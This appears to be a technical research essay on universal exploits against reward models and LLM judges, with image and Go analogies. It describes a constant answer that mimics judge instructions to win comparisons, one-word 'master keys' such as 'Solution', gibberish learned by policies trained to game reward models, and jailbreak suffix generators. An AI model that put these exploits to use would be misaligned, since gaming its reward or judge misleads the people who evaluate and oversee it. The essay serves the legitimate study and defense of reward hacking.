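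The two models differed even more in what they scored lowest. The first gave its lowest scores, around −9.6, mainly to slurs and words for violence, while the second gave its lowest, down to −11.4, mainly to code fragments. Both also ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in responses that people rejected in the preference data.

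All ten models agreed with one another to some extent. Models with similar positions on the public benchmark RewardBench agreed more, and so did models built on the same base model. Together these two factors explained 80% of the variation in agreement.

Christian and colleagues ran a second test of how much the models agree, using more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from Wikipedia as possible answers to a similar question. The average correlation between two models' rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, so two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' average correlation with rankings by internet users was 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. One reward model's top answer may therefore rank much lower with another.

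The highest-scoring answer also depended on the prompt. Replacing "greatest" with "best" barely changed the rankings, but when the question asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative meanings rose to the top. Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the "worst" ranking was not simply the "best" ranking reversed.

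The last three come closest to a universal answer in this experiment, but "depends" is a fairly reasonable reply to either question, so a high score for it isn't obviously an error. The questions were also all very similar. The experiment didn't test "depends" on something like a request for a computer program, where it would probably do badly.

Longer answers can score higher. Christian and colleagues adapted the gradient search that Zou and colleagues had used for jailbreak suffixes, and ran it on the smaller of the two models described above. The best three-token answer the search found for the "greatest" question scored 9.4, twice the score of the best single token. The best it found for the "worst" question scored only 4.6.

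When answers could be longer and the prompt didn't ask for a single word, the search could also start from a sentence saying that the question has no objective answer. From there it reached scores of 9.3 for "best" and 7.7 for "worst". Both results still stressed that the matter is subjective or open to debate, but in different and mostly ungrammatical words. So an approach can carry over between prompts even when the exact text doesn't.

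### A model that always gives the same answer

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model", a program that ignores the prompt and always returns the same text, on three public benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. The largest, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 instructions, and for each one the judge compares the null model's answer with a reference model's.

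The null model won 86.5% of these comparisons, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry at the time. Both figures are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, and this correction favored the null model's short text. Without it, the null model won 76.9% and the best entry 51.3%. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about the same as the leading entry, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the leading entry scored 8.96.

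Zheng and colleagues first tried constant answers that praised themselves or told the judge to pick them, and these won less than 1% of comparisons. The text that worked imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. It told the judge to ignore the answers it had been reading, then presented a fake comparison in which the instruction was to output nothing and both answers were empty. Because the answers were identical, the judge tended to pick the first, which the text had labeled as the null model's. The text was also built to win when the benchmark swapped the order of the answers.

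The null model's fixed text could win comparisons easily, which Raina and colleagues' phrases could not do, because it replaced the comparison with a different one. Their phrases only tried to influence the original comparison.

Zheng and colleagues then added a prefix and improved it by random search. The search changed a few tokens at a time and kept the changes that raised the judge's average probability of choosing the null model on a handful of instructions from a different public collection. The table shows the corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for three judges.

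| Judge | Fake comparison only | With a prefix found on other instructions | With a prefix found on the test instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.8% | 86.5% | not reported |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.9% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.4% | 95.1% | 99.4% |

The fake comparison by itself almost never fooled the Llama models, possibly because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4. The prefix made up for that, and it transferred well to new prompts in this case, losing only about four points because it was found without the test instructions.

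The fake comparison probably has no direct equivalent for a reward model, which doesn't read written grading instructions that a response could imitate. It matters more where a judge supplies the reward. All three judges are also old. Still, the result shows that a fixed answer can beat good answers to hundreds of unrelated requests when scored by a judge that generally agrees with people.

No experiment has settled this question for reward models. The gibberish from Zhang and colleagues' attack policy scored well above GPT-5's answers on average, but the policy generated a new response for each prompt. A simple test would be to score one of those responses, unchanged, on all the other prompts.

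### Why one shared search can beat many separate ones

If an attacker could search without limit, a separate attack on each input would always do at least as well as a universal one. Real attackers have a limited number of queries, so a universal attack can do better. Its search uses queries only to test candidates on one set of inputs, and the result can then be applied to any number of new inputs without more queries, whereas separate attacks need a new search for each input.

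Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker wants to fool a reward model on 10,000 prompts by trying random candidate texts. One candidate in 1,000 works on any given prompt, but only one in 20,000 is universal, meaning it works on 90% of prompts. The attacker can either divide the queries equally among the prompts, or test each candidate on the same ten prompts and use the best one on all 10,000.

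| Total queries | Prompts fooled by separate searches | Prompts fooled by one shared search (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 35% |
| 1 million | 10% | 89% |
| 10 million | 63% | 90% |
| 50 million | 99% | 90% |

With a million queries, each separate search gets only 100 tries, while the shared search tests 100,000 candidates, so it almost certainly finds a universal text even though such texts are 20 times rarer. The separate searches overtake it only at around 23 million queries. If universal texts were much rarer, say one in a billion, the shared search would do worse however many queries were allowed.

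The null model's prefix shows how many queries a shared text can save. The search against GPT-4 used ten instructions and 384 steps. If each step took one query per instruction, that was 3,840 queries, which would have allowed fewer than five tries on each of the 805 test instructions. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports a case where a shared text did better than separate searches. On an automated decision model, one shared text per dataset changed 43% of the decisions on unseen cases, while separate searches changed 32% and were still improving when their queries ran out.

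Training a policy similarly spreads the work of finding exploits across prompts, since every update changes the weights used for all prompts and a typical run samples only a few responses to each. This is a better reason to expect shared exploits than the idea that a network can't represent a separate one for each prompt. But it doesn't favor fixed texts over a rule that produces a different exploit for each prompt, because such a rule would spread the work just as widely, provided that training can find it.

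### Could training find such an answer?

Even if a winning text exists, a policy may not find it from a normal starting point. The null model's text is about 200 tokens long and copies the layout of instructions that the policy never sees, so an ordinary language model has almost no chance of writing it. Writing only half of it might not earn anything either. Against the Llama-3-8B judge, the fake comparison without its prefix won 2.9% of the time. The random search could still make progress because it tracked the judge's probability of choosing the null model, which can rise while the verdict stays the same. A policy whose reward is just a win or a loss doesn't get that signal.

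The phrases found by Raina and colleagues would be easier for a policy to learn because each word raised the score. For replies, the average score rose from 2.93 without the phrase to 3.61, 4.12, 4.42 and 4.63 as the four words were added in turn. A policy that occasionally used the first word would be rewarded for it, use it more often, and later have the chance to add the second. The obstacle is the vocabulary, since the search tried every word in its list, including words like "superexcellently" that a language model hardly ever writes and that a KL penalty would discourage.

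A phrase that became common in the policy's responses would probably also remain common. Once every response in a group contains it, it gives none of them an advantage, but a response that left it out would score below the group's average.

Reward models' preferences only partly match what language models tend to write. Christian and colleagues listed the most likely first tokens of several Gemma language models for the "greatest thing" prompt. "Love" was near the top for most of them, as it was for many of the reward models, but "sonder" wasn't in the top twenty for any of them. Among the tokens that were likely for both "best" and "worst" prompts, flexible answers such as "depends" did not stand out as they had with the reward models. These language models had not been trained against the ten reward models, so the comparison shows only what a policy might write before such training.

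The reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect was still statistically significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question and in eight for the "worst". They suspect the effect comes from the language models that developers build reward models on. If so, some of the scoring errors favor text that a policy already writes often, and the policy is most likely to come across those errors during training. The stock openers that Zhao and colleagues' policy came to use were this kind of text, short and common phrases that the starting model could easily have produced.

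## Can a single network learn a different exploit for each input?

A policy reads its prompt, so it might learn to produce a different exploit for each prompt. Image researchers have studied a version of this question since 2017 by training one network to produce changes to an image that fool another network.

### Networks that could read the image but mostly ignored it

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks that take an image and return an altered version of it. The altered image should make a fixed classifier give a label that the attacker has chosen. Training picks the attacking network's weights θ as follows:

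minimize over θ: average over images x of [ w × (distance from g(x) to x) + (distance from the classifier's output on g(x) to the desired output) ]

Here g(x) is the altered image, and w sets how heavily the objective penalises changes to the original. The objective is much like RLHF with a KL penalty, since it averages over inputs, favours a particular output from the network under attack, and penalises moving away from a starting point. On handwritten digits, lowering w from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one design's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals.

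Baluja and Fischer compared two kinds of attacking network on ImageNet photographs. One kind output a perturbation to add to the photograph, and the other redrew the whole photograph. Each network had one target label, and the table shows how often the classifier gave that label to the altered versions of 1,000 photographs not used in training.

| Attacking network | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
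|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million weights, outputs a perturbation | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| 234 million weights, outputs a perturbation | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| 3.4 million weights, redraws the photograph | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |

Both perturbation designs learned to mostly ignore the photograph and add nearly the same change to every image. For the soccer ball target, that change looked like part of a ball in one corner. The redrawing networks changed each photograph differently. One darkened the lines on the tarmac beneath a space shuttle, and the classifier then labelled the picture a zebra.

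The success rates don't show which attack is stronger, because Baluja and Fischer set no fixed limit on the size of the change and the redrawing networks altered much more of each picture. The more useful finding is that the largest network still learned something close to a universal perturbation, even though it had about seventy times as many weights as the smallest. Baluja and Fischer suspect that its last layer made this easy, since it has separate weights for every pixel. They also trained each network on only a tenth of the ImageNet training images, and longer training might have produced more varied changes.

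A policy resembles the redrawing networks because it writes the whole response, which has to vary with the prompt anyway. But it starts from a model that already writes reasonable answers, and a KL penalty discourages large changes to them, so adding the same thing to every answer may be the easiest way to learn to raise the reward. In Zhao and colleagues' training run, the policy collapsed into stock openers and behaved more like the perturbation networks, although it had billions of weights and read every question.

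### What reading the image adds

Measuring how much an attacking network gains from reading the input requires two networks that differ only in whether they receive it. The network in Hayes and Danezis (2017), *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, receives 100 random numbers instead of an image and outputs a perturbation that has to work on any photograph. With a maximum pixel change of 10, these perturbations gave error rates of 77% to 88% on three ImageNet classifiers, slightly higher than those from the search method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in the same tests.

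Different random numbers give different perturbations, so one network can hold many universal exploits. Hayes and Danezis checked whether this variety weakened the attack by training another version that always received the same random numbers. The two versions did about equally well on CIFAR-10. Storing many exploits therefore seems to weaken the attack little, if at all, and choosing the right one for each input may be the harder part.

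*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that another attacking network by Hayes and Danezis cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 6.8%. Their universal perturbations gave error rates of 67% to 85% on the same dataset. The network's attack looks much stronger, but it may have been allowed larger or smaller changes to the images, because the survey calls the changes imperceptible without giving a numerical limit.

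*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) has the best comparison. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues trained a universal version, which received a fixed random pattern, and a version that received the photograph. The two had similar network designs and the same limit on the size of the change. The table gives success rates at a maximum pixel change of 10. The last row is for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and its success rate is the share of pixels that get the label the attacker wanted.

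| Goal | Network under attack | Universal perturbation | Network that reads the image | Possible size of the amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change of label | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% | 2.9 to 19.2 points |
| Any change of label | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% | 0 to 15.9 points |
| Any change of label | Inception-v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% | 0 to 1.7 points |
| One chosen label (average over ten) | Inception-v3 | 52.0% | 89.1% | 0 to 10.9 points |
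| A chosen label for every pixel | FCN-8s | 92.1% | 96.3% | 0 to 3.7 points |

Poursaeed and colleagues didn't report success rates for a separate search on each image, so the last column gives a range for the amortization gap, calculated from the results they did report. The upper end follows because a separate search can't succeed on more than 100% of images. The lower end of 2.9 points on VGG-16 follows because a thorough search can't do worse than the universal perturbation.

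The true gaps are probably near the upper ends of these ranges. Park and colleagues' per-image search succeeded on every image under a tighter limit, although on a different classifier. If per-image search also succeeds on every image here, a single network that reads the image falls 2 to 19 points short of it, depending on the classifier.

In theory, a network that reads the image can do at least as well as a single fixed pattern. It did worse on VGG-16, so the training must have fallen short of the best network. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that on this task the networks converged to simple patterns that changed the label of most images, though the patterns contained features of each photograph. On the two VGG classifiers, reading the image changed the success rate by only three or four points in either direction.

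Reading the image helped far more when the attacker wanted one particular label, raising the rate from 52.0% to 89.1%. A single pattern that makes the classifier see any photograph as a teapot has to overcome what each photograph already contains, which varies. Reading the image also helped on Inception-v3 when any change of label would do. However, Poursaeed and colleagues used a different training loss for at least one of the Inception-v3 results and drew the ten target labels at random, so small differences between the columns mean little.

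The street-scene experiment also varied the maximum pixel change. At a limit of 5, reading the image raised the success rate from 79.5% to 87.0%, and at 20 it raised it from 97.2% to 98.2%. The gain was smaller at 20 mostly because the universal perturbation already had few failures left to remove. At each limit, the network that read the image removed between a third and just over half of the universal perturbation's failures.

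These results suggest that a fixed exploit is a good guide to what a trained attacker can do when many different changes would succeed, but a poor one when the attacker needs a specific result. The case of a policy seeking a high score probably falls somewhere in between.

### The same comparison for text

*AdvPrompter* (2024) trains a language model to write a jailbreak suffix for each harmful request, including requests it didn't see in training. Earlier search methods could also tailor a suffix to one request, but to handle new requests quickly they had to reuse one fixed suffix.

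*AdvPrompter* generates a suffix in one or two seconds, while the earlier searches took from 20 minutes to several hours. For 10,000 requests, separate 20-minute searches would take one machine about 139 days, while the trained model would take less than six hours at two seconds per request, not counting its training.

*SALSA* (2026) describes a second attack that reads the request, Liao and Sun's AmpleGCG (2024), which trains a model on suffixes from earlier searches to produce more of them for a given request. *SALSA* itself learns a distribution over suffixes without reading the request, much as Hayes and Danezis did with images. It treats universality as a "graded, measurable property" of each suffix, which might work on 5% of requests or on 90%.

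No published experiment seems to compare all three kinds of attack on text with the same target, requests and length limit. The closest for reward models is the gibberish-writing policy of Zhang, Huo and colleagues, but it doesn't show how much reading the prompt adds to the score. A complete test on one reward model would compare average scores over the same new prompts for the best single text, a trained policy's responses, and those responses after a separate search has improved each one further. The difference between the last two averages would be a direct, if slightly low, estimate of the amortization gap.

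### One adversary against KataGo

FAR AI's essay cites an attack on the Go program KataGo. The attacker makes a series of discrete choices, as a policy does with tokens, and learns from which choices win.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network to beat one frozen version of the Go program KataGo. The attacker had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position and use the output to predict KataGo's replies while looking ahead.

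The attacker started with random weights, so it would almost never have beaten a strong program and would have had little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later to versions that looked further ahead.

Wang and colleagues trained their first attacker with only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. KataGo's network had estimated its own chance of winning at above 99.5%. They then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker against the altered program.

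The new attacker, which FAR AI's essay cites, needed far more computation and found a different weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. But it loses to human amateurs, so it isn't a strong player in general.

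A Go expert on the team analysed its games. In a typical win, the attack went like this:

1. The attacker played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10.
2. Around move 20, it formed a small group in one quarter of the board that looked lost by any normal judgement. Elsewhere it played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.
3. From move 74, it used the apparently lost stones to start surrounding KataGo's. This led KataGo to form a group that looped around and joined up with itself in a ring.
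4. Over more than 100 moves, it slowly closed off the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a beginner might find. It didn't, and the capture reversed the game.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that such programs struggle to judge the status of ring-shaped groups, which are very rare in normal play. In the games the attacker won, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

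The attacker developed this plan gradually over about 545 million training steps. The expert studied games sampled from different stages of that training. Early on, the attacker beat weak versions of KataGo in ways that showed no consistent strategy a person could follow. By about 220 million steps, it was luring KataGo into building a large group with few empty points left next to it, and making distracting threats around that group. These groups usually weren't rings, but from about 270 million steps they mostly were. The attacker learned only near the end of training to set the trap early enough to beat a KataGo that looked many moves ahead.

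Training moved from scattered exploits to one that recurred in game after game, which supports part of the claim under test. It isn't clear that the shared weights caused this. The ring may be the weakness that survives best as the opponent gets stronger, and a separate search on each game might also have found it.

### Is a recurring plan a universal attack?

Under the narrow definition, the ring plan isn't a universal attack, because the attacker doesn't play the same moves in every game. If KataGo always replied in the same way, the attacker could win every game from the same side by replaying one recorded win. But KataGo's replies vary, and any reply can make the next recorded move useless or illegal.

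Wang and colleagues tested simple fixed rules, such as playing random moves along the edge, filling the board in a spiral, or mirroring KataGo's last move. The edge rule won 45% of games against KataGo without look-ahead, with KataGo playing black. None of the rules worked well against a KataGo that looked at even four positions per move or had the rule against early passing. The researchers designed the rules after watching the trained attacker and didn't optimize them, so a better fixed rule could exist. Still, someone who tried only these rules would have concluded that KataGo with a little look-ahead was safe.

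Under the broad definition, the plan was close to universal, and the outcome depended on how well the attacker carried it out on each board. In all ten of the attacker's losses that the expert examined, it had still built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the attacker could have captured the group but made a mistake. In the other six, KataGo broke out, often with moves that it might have played anyway.

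The plan also transferred better than the trained network did. Without further training, the network won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The Go expert learned the plan from the attacker's games and, playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also beat Leela Zero searching 100,000 positions per move. Evidently the programs shared the weakness, but much of the network's skill in exploiting it was specific to KataGo. The expert also relied on a good deal of judgement, so these wins don't show that a written description of the plan would be enough.

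The Go attack is best described as an amortized attack with a large shared part. Its plan corresponds to the direction that all inputs share in the earlier vector example, and its choice of moves corresponds to the part that a network has to predict from the input. *SALSA*'s graded measure is useful here if we specify what we are grading. The instruction "trap a ring-shaped group" applies in nearly every game on a board of at least 12 by 12, where the attacker gets its wins, but a particular move at a particular point applies in very few.

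A list of fixed phrases could miss this kind of weakness in a reward model. An auditor would do better to describe a suspected weakness as a rule and have a language model apply it to each prompt, which is roughly what the human expert did in Go.

The Go attacker searched 600 positions before each move and consulted KataGo's own network as it did so. A policy in RLHF usually can't search ahead or query the reward model while it writes an answer. The attacker's 97% win rate therefore depends partly on a fresh search on each board, and its network might do worse without search. Against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, a better attack could add at most 2.7 percentage points to the win rate, but that limit applies to the attacker's network and search together.

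The attacker also trained against a series of opponents that got harder only when it was ready. A policy trained against one strong reward model has no such gradual progression, and it may never find an exploit that works only after many coordinated steps. But developers can create a similar progression by accident if they repeatedly patch a reward model and keep training the same policy against each new version.

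## What do policies learn when they are trained against a flawed reward model?

The Go attacker trained against an opponent, but a few other researchers have trained policies to produce text that scores well with a reward model or judge. Some of those policies went badly wrong. These runs are the closest evidence on whether a policy learns one exploit for all prompts or a different one for each, although the researchers were mostly studying other questions.

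### Three tests for a shared exploit

In an overlap test, researchers list the phrases that recur in the policy's answers to many unrelated prompts. They make the same list for the model before training, since any model repeats itself to some extent. If training added many phrases, the policy has probably learned something it can reuse across prompts.

A transplant test takes the response that the policy wrote for one prompt and scores it, unchanged, as a response to other prompts. If y(x) is the policy's response to prompt x, and r is the reward model's score, then

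Transplant loss = average over x of r(x, y(x)) − average over x and other prompts x′ of r(x′, y(x))

A loss near zero means the response scores just as well on prompts it wasn't written for. An honest answer has a large loss because, for example, a good story about a dog doesn't answer a question about tax. The test also takes little compute. Zhang, Huo and colleagues, who trained the gibberish-writing policy, collected 800 responses to 100 test prompts. Scoring each response on the other 99 prompts would take 79,200 reward model evaluations, slightly fewer than the policy's training used in one pass through its prompts.

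A search test, as suggested earlier, compares each of the policy's responses with a version improved by a separate search. The average rise in the reward model's score is a low estimate of the amortization gap.

The overlap and transplant tests can disagree, and the combination of their results is informative. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for a policy rewarded for passing software tests.

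| Do phrases recur across prompts? | Does a response still score on other prompts? | What the policy probably learned | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One universal exploit | It ends every program with a signal of success before any test runs |
| No | Yes | Many interchangeable universal exploits | It sends that signal in a hundred different ways |
| Yes | No | A shared frame with contents that fit the prompt | It wraps a list of the expected answers in the same lines of code each time |
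| No | No | A rule whose output depends on the prompt, or honest work | It copies answers that it finds in the task's files, or it solves the task |

Every honest policy falls in the bottom row, so these two tests alone can't show that a policy is exploiting anything. They can also miss very general exploits. Zhang and colleagues review earlier findings that reward models favour flattering responses, and overly long ones regardless of quality. A policy that pads every answer may write different padding each time, and its answer to one prompt is useless on another. Researchers could catch this by applying the habit, rather than the text, to other answers, for example by padding ordinary answers and checking whether their scores rise.

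The habit of writing long answers is also hard to remove by averaging the scores of several reward models. According to Zhang and colleagues, reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, so a strange string that one model scores highly may well get a low score from the others. But if the preference data favour long answers, every model in the group will probably learn that preference. This may partly explain why Eisenstein and colleagues, in a 2023 paper cited by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

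### The run that produced the "master keys"

Zhao and colleagues weren't trying to attack the judge when their training collapsed into stock openers. Responses shrank sharply to under 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. One of the openers was a full sentence, "Let's solve this problem step by step."

This is a rough overlap result. The researchers describe a handful of recurring phrases, but in their main results they don't report how often each one appeared or whether the policy used different phrases for different questions.

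Their next experiment in effect tested whether such responses would work outside the training run. They gave a range of judges ten short responses, which they call "master keys", each as the complete answer to every question in five datasets. Three of the ten were openers from the collapsed run. The others were "Solution" in three more languages, three punctuation marks and a blank space. The table shows how often the judge from the training run, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted six of them.

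| Complete response | Mixed subjects | Natural reasoning | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Olympiad-level maths (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solution" | 69.2% | 72.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| "Thought process:" | 67.0% | 68.3% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 70.5% | 66.7% | 90.8% | 86.1% | 76.7% |
| A colon | 49.2% | 66.7% | 90.8% | 86.6% | 49.3% |
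| A blank space | 49.7% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| "Solution" in Japanese | 25.0% | 35.0% | 77.2% | 55.1% | 12.9% |

"Solution" is the best of the ten responses, or within 1.3 percentage points of the best, on all five datasets. A policy that chose its phrase by question type would therefore gain almost nothing over one that always wrote "Solution". Choosing a phrase for each question might gain more, but at most 9 to 31 points, depending on the dataset, because the reward can't exceed 1. This is the clearest case in which a universal attack predicts what a trained policy exploits.

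The policy could still have earned more reward by choosing its response based on the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the questions are easy, and that the policy can honestly solve 95% of those and 20% of the hard ones. Suppose also that the judge accepts "Solution" 80% of the time on both. Trying to solve every question earns an average reward of 0.575, and always writing "Solution" earns 0.8. Solving the easy questions and writing "Solution" on the hard ones would earn 0.875. The collapse to under 30 tokens suggests that the real policy didn't learn such a mixture. Once "Solution" earns more than honest work on average, every update that makes it more likely on hard questions probably makes it more likely on easy ones too, because the same weights produce both. The policy may then lose its ability to solve questions honestly before it learns when to use it.

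### Why an empty answer can pass

The judge accepted a blank space as the answer to 89% of the arithmetic questions, which suggests that its verdict hardly depended on the response. Zhao and colleagues also removed the question from the judge's instructions, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The average acceptance rate over the ten master keys then fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0% on AIME. On the natural reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

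When the judge is given the question and a correct reference answer, it may partly check whether those two agree. A wrong answer would disturb that agreement but a response with no content would not, which could explain why the exploit works on so many questions. The researchers recommend leaving the question out of the judge's input for maths, but warn that judges often need it for general reasoning.

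The exploit transferred only partly between judges. Averaged over all ten master keys and all five datasets, Llama-3-70B accepted the keys 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 12.4%. The rates also varied by dataset. Claude 4 accepted 0.7% on mixed subjects and 28.2% on AIME, while GPT-4o accepted 10.4% and 3.6%. On MATH, Claude 4 accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time but "Thought process:" only 23.8% of the time. A second judge could therefore be a good check on one set of questions and a poor one on another.

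Some familiar remedies were unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason before answering and took a majority vote over five verdicts, the average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Using a larger judge didn't reliably help either. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion weights had low acceptance rates and accurate verdicts, but the acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

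The researchers also searched for phrases whose vector representations are close to those of known master keys. "Mental process", a neighbour of "Thought process:", got past GPT-4o on 16.1% of the arithmetic questions, compared with 21.1% for the original. So the flaw extends to similar phrases, and a policy doesn't have to find one exact string.

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. They took 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. They labelled these fragments as wrong answers, made sure none matched the ten master keys, and added them to the original set. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set.

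| Judge with 7 billion weights | Average acceptance of master keys | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuned on those plus the 20,000 fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a judge, and the fragments removed most of what was left. The repaired judge also agreed with people as closely as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.90 for both. However, these tests used fixed responses, and a new policy trained against the repaired judge might find a different exploit.

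### The gibberish study

Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for flaws in the reward model. A language model outputs a list of numbers, each standing for a token in that model's own vocabulary. Unlike in ordinary training, the researchers put a fixed mapping between the policy and the reward model, so the reward model scored different text from what the policy had written.

The researchers tried two mappings. In the "identity" mapping, Qwen3-8B wrote the response, and the researchers looked up its token numbers in the token table of a Llama-based reward model. In the "random permutation", Llama-3.1-8B wrote the response, and the researchers shuffled the token table it shares with the reward model. They shuffled it once, before training, and used the same shuffled table for every prompt. Under both mappings, a fluent story reached the reward model as unrelated fragments.

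The reward model scored those fragments, and the training algorithm used the scores to adjust the policy's probabilities for its own unmapped tokens. The 10,000 training prompts came from real conversations between users and chatbots. The 100 test prompts came from a different collection, which covers facts, creative writing, opinions and requests for something random. The policy could write up to 2,048 tokens per response, and training used no KL penalty. The table shows mean scores on the test prompts and, in brackets, the share of responses that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

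| Reward model | GPT-5's answers | Random tokens | Policy with the identity mapping | Policy with the random permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama-based | 17.48 | −3.42 (0%) | 33.64 (97.6%) | 43.78 (100%) |
| Skywork, Qwen-based | 8.12 | −7.94 (1.0%) | 16.86 (97.9%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

The high scores came almost entirely from training. Before training, the permuted responses had a mean score of −18.15 on the Llama-based model, well below random tokens, and only 9 of 800 outscored GPT-5.

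The study can't show directly whether the policy learned one exploit or many, because it doesn't measure the overlap between responses to different prompts, score any response on another prompt, or run a separate search for each prompt. A few of its figures offer hints about this.

The policy must have learned something general, because it succeeded on prompts from a collection it hadn't trained on. A full pass through the training prompts also takes only about 156 updates of 64 prompts each, so the policy is unlikely to have learned thousands of unrelated exploits.

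The permuted policy's scores also seem to depend much less on the prompt than GPT-5's. On the request for a story about a girl and her dog, GPT-5 scored 13 points above its average with the Llama-based model, while the permuted policy scored almost exactly its average. With the Qwen-based model, GPT-5 scored 14.38 on that prompt, where its average was 8.12, and the permuted policy scored 15.56, where its average was 14.81.

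The failures also suggest a universal exploit. In the bottom right cell of the table, 57 of the 800 responses failed to beat GPT-5, and 48 of those came from six of the 100 prompts, on which all eight responses failed. A policy whose exploit earned about 15 points on any prompt would produce this pattern, because it would lose with nearly every response on the few prompts where GPT-5 scores higher. But a rule that fits each response to its prompt could also produce steady scores, and the exploit might work badly on those six prompts.

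Comparing the two mappings partly tests how well the policies searched. Both policies could in principle send the Llama-based model nearly any sequence of tokens, and both faced the same 100 prompts. Since the permuted policy averaged 43.78, the best possible responses to these prompts must average at least that much. The identity policy therefore scored at least 10 points below what a perfect search on each prompt separately would have reached. Having to use one set of weights for every prompt can't explain these 10 points, because the permuted policy had to do the same. The two policies started in different places and found different gibberish, much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got a different universal perturbation each time they reordered the images.

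Zhang and colleagues also truncated the identity policy's responses at 256-token intervals and scored the results. Every truncated version scored below GPT-5's average. The mean score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens and above 30 at the full 2,048. The experiment can't separate the effect of total length from that of the content of the last 256 tokens, but either way a search for short phrases would have missed this exploit. If the exploit is universal, it is very different from "Solution", which is also universal.

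### What the mapping and the missing penalty change

In ordinary RLHF, the policy starts by writing sensible answers, and the reward model scores exactly what the policy writes. To reach high-scoring gibberish, the policy would first have to write some low-scoring gibberish. Random tokens score about 21 points below GPT-5's answers. Even long pieces of the identity policy's finished exploit still score at least 10 points below those answers. If an ordinary policy drifted slightly towards gibberish, its score would drop and training would push it back.

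The mapping removes this barrier because all of the policy's responses are gibberish from the start. The policy begins with a score of −18 and has no sensible answers to return to, so training can raise the reward only by finding gibberish that scores higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard updates are enough to discover such exploits. That is true of the update rule, but their experiment doesn't show that an ordinary policy would find them from its usual starting point.

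The lack of a KL penalty also matters. By the earlier calculation for a penalty on the reward, a fixed exploit still raises the penalized reward when its extra score is larger than β times the KL divergence it adds, in nats. At β = 0.1, the permuted policy's gain of about 26 points over GPT-5 would offset 263 nats. Spread over 2,048 tokens, that is about 0.13 nats per token, so for the gibberish to break even, the reference model would have to give each token a probability of about 0.88 on average. Endless repetition of one word might come close to this, but the policy's mixture of code, punctuation and scraps of several languages probably wouldn't.

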